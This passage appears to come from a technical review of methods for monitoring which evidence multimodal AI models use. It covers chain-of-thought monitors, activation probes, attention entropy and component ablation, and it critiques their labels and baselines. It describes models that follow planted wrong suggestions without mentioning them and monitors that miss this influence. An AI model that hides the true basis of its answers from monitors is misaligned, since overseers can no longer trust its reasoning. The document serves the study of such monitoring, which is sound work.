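Sánchez Villegas and colleagues come closest to testing monitors against a causal label. They took image-only mathematics problems from the MathVerse collection and added to each a written suggestion that favored a wrong answer. Some suggestions were opinions from an expert or the user, and others resembled leaked information. The suggestion was the only text that supported any particular answer, so any effect it had on the model's answer was an effect of the text.

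The monitoring tests covered two instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 32B) and two models trained to reason at length (Qwen3-VL-Thinking 8B and 32B). Each model answered every problem ten times with the suggestion and ten times without it. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in more than half of its runs without the suggestion. They then measured how much the suggestion changed the answers:

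total effect = P(suggested answer | suggestion present) − P(suggested answer | suggestion absent)

If a model gives the suggested answer in seven of ten runs with the suggestion and one of ten without it, the total effect is 0.6, so the suggestion changed at least about six of the ten answers. One of the seven matching answers would probably have occurred anyway, but there is no way to tell which one. The label therefore describes the model's behavior on a problem, not the cause of any single answer. It is also imprecise for a single problem, because with ten runs per condition the 95% margin of error on the 0.6 estimate is about 0.34. Averages over many problems are much more reliable.

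All but one of the main types of suggestion consistently moved answers toward the suggested option. For the weakest type, most models showed a positive effect in fewer than 10% of cases. The researchers were right to treat the monitor's scores there as unreliable, because there was so little influence to detect.

Another model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, served as the monitor in two tasks. In the first, it received the suggestion along with the reasoning and judged whether the suggestion had influenced the answer. In the second, the prompt didn't mention a suggestion, and the monitor judged whether the answer relied on the image.

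The basic score is sensitivity, the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by specificity, the share of other answers that it does not flag. A sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 give 0.56. Flagging answers by coin flip gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging every answer gives 0, because the specificity is 0. The full version also uses the total effect, to account for suggested answers that the model would have given anyway.

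### Why the two kinds of model gave opposite results

For the reasoning-trained models, the monitor was better at detecting the known suggestion than at naming the modality. The suggestion often appears in these models' reasoning, so a monitor that is given the suggestion can check for it. The reasoning also contains many observations about the diagram, and when the monitor was not given the suggestion, it often classified such answers as based on the image.

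The instruction-tuned models showed the reverse. They rarely mentioned the suggestion, but their reasoning was short enough that a mismatch with the answer stood out. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and gave the suggested answer of 90° without explanation. The monitor missed the suggestion's influence in the first task, but in the second it correctly classified the answer as not based on the image.

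The monitor's instructions explain part of this reversal. In the first task, a suggestion counts as an influence only if the model explicitly mentions it, which lowers the scores for models that rarely mention suggestions. Removing the standard chat formatting from the prompt made instruction-tuned models mention suggestions more often, and the monitor's scores on the first task rose, so those scores partly measure how openly a model writes about a suggestion.

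Sánchez Villegas and colleagues argue that long, fluent reasoning hides reliance on text. Their main example is weak support for this because the text's influence was visible in the reasoning. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length from the diagram, checked it by a second method, and then openly switched to the suggested answer. The monitor classified the answer as based on the image, but its explanation wrongly gave the calculated length as the model's final answer. The monitor's instructions also called for the other category when a model abandons its observations.

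A better monitor might avoid such mistakes. The researchers tried two other monitors on the modality task. InternVL3-38B scored lower than the original monitor for every model, while GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original in a smaller check. This suggests that the task is difficult for several monitors, but none of the three was among the strongest models available.

A more basic problem is that the suggested answers were always wrong, and the researchers kept only problems the models usually solved. Almost any wrong answer was therefore likely to come from a run with a suggestion. Someone with the answer key could get a good score by flagging every wrong answer and ignoring the reasoning. The monitor had no answer key, but in the 55° example it reacted partly to faulty geometry, which is a sign of error rather than text use. Adding correct suggestions to problems the model usually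 gets wrong would separate text use from error.

The reasoning may also leave out the cause because the model has already settled on an answer. In separate tests without suggestions, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues identified the earliest step after which a model's preferred answer no longer changed. With no limit on reasoning length, the median for Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers was step 0 (before it had written anything) in the instruction-tuned version and step 6 in the reasoning-trained version. For the reasoning-trained version's wrong answers, the median was step 1. Most of the text after that point elaborated on the answer the model had already chosen.

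A label that names only the modality can also be too coarse. When the researchers put the written suggestion inside the image, its influence and the monitor's scores mostly stayed about the same. A report that the answer relied on the image would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the answer relied on the suggestion or the diagram. The channel and the form of evidence need separate labels, as in the items that pair photographs with pictures of written words.

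### Probes that predict which source a model will follow

A probe can work even when a model writes nothing about its sources. Yan and colleagues trained one on each layer of several open omni-modal models, using items in which the image, recording and text all conflicted. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers:

(p_text, p_image, p_audio) = softmax(θᵀh + b)

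Here h is the activation vector scaled to length 1, and θ and b are the probe's learned parameters. Softmax converts the results into three probabilities that add up to 1. The probe was trained to match the probabilities that the model itself gave to the three answer options. Each label therefore shows which answer the model chose and gives some information about how close the choice was. It doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently if that source had changed.

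Each model had 3,000 items, balanced across the three sources, with a tenth set aside for testing. The best probe, on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, was about 90% accurate at identifying the source the model would follow.

Yan and colleagues then applied the trained probes, without retraining, to three existing hallucination tests. One was POPE, which asks whether a named object is in a photograph. For each test, they specified an interfering source that could mislead the model (the text, on POPE) and used the probability the probe assigned to that source as a risk score.

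They evaluated the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averaged 0.94 on POPE and ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 on the other tests.

| Model on POPE | Share of answers that were hallucinations | AUROC | Best F1 |
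|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | about 2% | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | about 5% | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-Omni | about 8% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm when errors are rare, as the last column shows. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that caught 54% of the hallucinations and was correct in 54% of its alarms would have an F1 of 0.54. The F1 values in the column are the best over all possible thresholds on the test data, so a threshold chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

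Suppose hallucinations are rare, occurring in 20 of 1,000 answers. A detector that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the other 980 raises 49 false alarms, so almost three-quarters of its alarms are false.

A bigger problem is that Yan and colleagues tested only questions whose correct answer was "no", so every "yes" was a hallucination by definition. Anyone who could see the model's answer would get an AUROC of 1 without a probe. The probe works before the answer appears, but the model's probability of answering "yes" is available at the same moment. The study compared the probe with random scores and a first-layer probe, both of which had an AUROC of about 0.5, but not with that probability.

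A false "yes" isn't necessarily text-following either. POPE's questions mention an object but, unlike a caption, don't assert that it is present. The model may say "yes" because it mistakes a dark cushion for a cat. Yan and colleagues show only that modality preference and hallucination are correlated, though they describe the preference as a cause. Even so, the probes trained on three-way conflicts ranked errors well on yes-or-no questions from other datasets, so they must have learned something more general than the details of their training items.

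### Early layers or middle layers?

Yan and colleagues conclude that the preference is absent from the early layers and emerges between 40% and 70% of the way through a model. But Piao and colleagues, using Tri-PvP, found that most of their probes beat chance within the first two layers. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and read the last prompt token, so neither the model nor the token position can explain the difference.

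Some of the difference comes from how the two groups define chance. Yan and colleagues describe accuracies of 30% to 55% in the early layers as near chance, but a probe guessing among three balanced classes would be right a third of the time and would rarely score above 39% on 300 test items. The Qwen2.5-Omni-7B probe reached about 50% before its steep rise to 90%, so the model's activations contained some information about the coming answer before the middle layers.

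The probes also had different tasks. Piao and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each source to predict whether the model's free-form answer would involve that source. A judge model read each answer to assign the label, so this label also reflects the answer chosen. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases, so chance is 50%. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the image probe reached about 80% when the image was a photograph, and came close to its final accuracy within the first few layers.

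An early signal in Tri-PvP may reflect the topic of the question. Its questions vary in wording, and the researchers randomly split items from all four topics into training and test sets. If a model follows the image more often on questions about animals than on those about emotions, a probe could beat chance by recognizing the topic. Information about the topic could reach the last token very early. Yan and colleagues used the same question for every item, which removes that clue. Training Piao and colleagues' probes on three topics and testing them on the fourth would show how much they rely on topic.

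The most plausible reading is that early layers contain clues that help predict the answer, while the choice becomes clear only in the middle layers. The two studies are compatible with this but don't establish it.

Some of the audio results are based on too few examples to be informative. Gemma 4 followed the audio in only about 1% of the items with a photograph and a natural sound, or roughly 20 of 2,000. The test set contains a fifth of those, about four positive cases, so a change in the prediction for one of them can move the balanced accuracy by more than 12 points. An audio probe that scores near 50% could mean that the model's activations contain no signal that it followed the audio, or that there were too few examples to find one.

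### Detecting conflict token by token

Both of those probes read the activations once, before the answer. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) trained probes to follow a conflict token by token through a model's reasoning.

A conflict in the input may not become active in the reasoning. For example, a caption may contradict a photograph without the model mentioning the caption. In one study, each item contained one of three conflicts: image against text, image against memory, or text against memory. Three open reasoning models wrote more than 7,500 chains of thought about these items, and 78% to 90% of each model's chains contained an active conflict.

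A language model read each chain and marked the passages where a conflict was active. Every token in a marked passage received the same label. The probe then classified the activations at each token as one of three kinds of conflict or no conflict. The labels therefore show where a conflict was apparent from the text, but not which source prevailed.

The probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. On the image-against-text items, one of the models wrote 1,769 tokens on average, and only 1.65% of them belonged to a conflict. With conflict tokens that rare, an 11.3% false-alarm rate is high. At the same error rates, the probe would correctly flag about 16 tokens and wrongly flag about 197.

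The results look much better for whole passages. Tang and colleagues scored each passage by its highest-scoring token and got AUROCs of 93.2% to 98.8% with a linear probe. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 10% of the other passages, it detected 76.9% to 97.8% of the target class. But a monitor that runs while a model is writing doesn't have passages already marked out for it, so its performance probably lies between these two sets of results.

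Because the labels came from reading the model's output, a program that reads the same output might do as well as the probe. The activations would be useful only if they revealed a conflict earlier, or revealed one that the model never wrote about. The second possibility can't be tested with these labels, because items where the model doesn't write about a conflict are labeled as having none.

The probe may also detect the type of item instead of the conflict. For two of the models, adding up the signals over a whole chain identified the text-against-memory items with 100% accuracy. Those items are non-visual, so the probe could be identifying them by their lack of visual content. Every item in the set contains some conflict, and the "no conflict" tokens come from the same chains, so the results don't show how often the probe would raise false alarms when all the sources agree.

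Tang and colleagues found the strongest signals in layers 15 to 22 of the two smaller models and around layer 39 of the larger one. This is closer to Yan and colleagues' account than to Piao and colleagues', though detecting a written conflict is different from predicting a choice between sources.

When the researchers used the probe to favor continuations it rated as free of conflict, obvious errors fell by about 30%. This worked when the goal was to follow the reliable source, but attempts to make the models follow the other source mostly failed. The probe's signal therefore helped suppress conflicts but gave little control over which source prevailed.

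### Attention and correct answers

Mukherjee and colleagues used a simpler internal measure on *C³PO*: how evenly a model spreads its attention across text, audio and images. They calculated the entropy of the three shares in the middle layers:

H = −(p_text log₂ p_text + p_audio log₂ p_audio + p_image log₂ p_image)

Entropy is highest, at 1.58 bits, when the three shares are equal, and falls to 0.57 bits when they are 90%, 5% and 5%. In five of six combinations of model and task category, entropy was significantly higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The pooled difference was 0.43 standard deviations on items with conflicting evidence and 0.21 on items that required combining evidence. The researchers left out video items because those items needed too much memory.

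These differences are too small for a useful alarm. If entropy followed a bell curve with the same spread for correct and wrong answers, a gap of 0.43 standard deviations would give an AUROC of about 0.62, and a gap of 0.21 would give about 0.56.

The label here recorded only whether a judge model marked the answer correct, not whether the evidence conflicted, which answer the model chose or which source it used. A model might concentrate its attention on the image while correctly ignoring a false narration, or spread its attention evenly and still be misled. The pattern also appeared on both kinds of item, so it isn't specific to conflict.

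Attention to text is especially easy to misread on these items because the text consisted mainly of the question and its formatting, while the competing claims were in the audio and images. Three of the models gave about 87% to 95% of their attention to text, so a monitor that equated attention with evidence use would report that they relied heavily on the text, even though it contained almost no evidence.

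### When a model registers the sound but follows the text

A model's activations can contain information about a source that the model doesn't follow. In the MCR-BENCH study, Wang and colleagues found internal signs of the conflict in one audio model, although false descriptions overturned most of the tested models' answers. Those signs are evidence that a conflict was present, but they can't show which source the model used.

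*Who Wins the Conflict?*, from June 2026, tested for causal effects by disabling parts of two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox. The researchers rebuilt conflicts from ALME with synthetic speech. They swapped activations between inputs with opposite facts to find the components that mattered most for each source. They selected enough components to retain most of the model's performance when the rest were disrupted, which took 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox.

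They then replaced the activations of these components with average values, either where the model processes the text or where it processes the audio. The table shows how often the models gave the audio-supported answer when they had to choose between two options.

| Model and altered fact | Intact model | Text components disabled | Audio components disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
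| Qwen2-Audio, adjective | 33% | 82% | 13% | 45% |
| Qwen2-Audio, negation | 40% | 67% | 45% | 55% |
| Ultravox, adjective | 37% | 92% | 4% | 39% |
| Ultravox, negation | 22% | 81% | 6% | 44% |

Disabling the text components made both models follow the audio far more often, so information from the recording was still available when they followed the text. Disabling the audio components usually made them follow the audio less often, except for Qwen2-Audio on negation, where the rate rose slightly, from 40% to 45%.

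The researchers conclude that the text components suppress the audio, but these figures could also arise without suppression. Suppose the text contributes 2 to the log-odds of the text's answer over the audio's, and the audio contributes −1. The model gives the text's answer. Removing the text switches the model to the audio's answer, even though the audio's contribution hasn't changed. To demonstrate suppression, an experiment would have to show that the audio contributes less when the text is present.

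This comes closest, of all the internal evidence here, to the label "source causally used". But the results are averages over many items, and the study didn't use them to score a monitor. As with the earlier probes for image and caption labels, finding the recording's content in the activations wouldn't show that that content affected the answer.

### Controls for a convincing test

Testing an evidence-use monitor first requires labels, which come from changing each source and rerunning the model, as in the two-by-two grid. It also requires a baseline that uses only the question, the sources and the final answer, not the reasoning or activations, and picks the source that matches the answer. This baseline can be hard to outperform on conflict items.

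Suppose a tester has labels for 1,000 conflict items. The figures below are invented, and every answer matches one of the two sources.

| Evidence-use label | Items | Baseline correct | Monitor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caption changed the answer | 600 | 600 | 560 |
| The photograph changed the answer | 300 | 300 | 280 |
| Neither source changed the answer | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

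The monitor identifies 60 of the 100 cases in which the model matched a source without using it, and the baseline identifies none. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it is 90% for both. Published results should therefore include a separate score for these cases. A monitor that reads reasoning should also be compared with a second baseline that sees the final answer without the reasoning.

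Tests also need aligned items, because the sources agree in most real inputs. The matching rule can't label these items, but the two-by-two grid can, including with the label "either source was enough". Aligned items also make it possible to measure a conflict detector's false alarms.

The content needs balancing so that a monitor can't infer the label from the topic or from whether the answer is correct. Mirror items help with the topic, and each source should also be right equally often. Otherwise, a monitor could learn that the model tends to follow captions about color, or that a wrong answer usually came from the text.

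Finally, the monitor should be tested on datasets that its makers didn't use to build it. If one dataset is split at random, the training and test items share question templates and often the same kinds of picture. Yan and colleagues applied their probes to three other datasets, though without causal labels for them. Monitors that read reasoning should likewise be tested on a misleading source whose form their instructions don't describe. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues point out that in ordinary use nobody knows in advance what the misleading cue will look like, so the monitor given a copy of the suggestion has help that a deployed one would lack.
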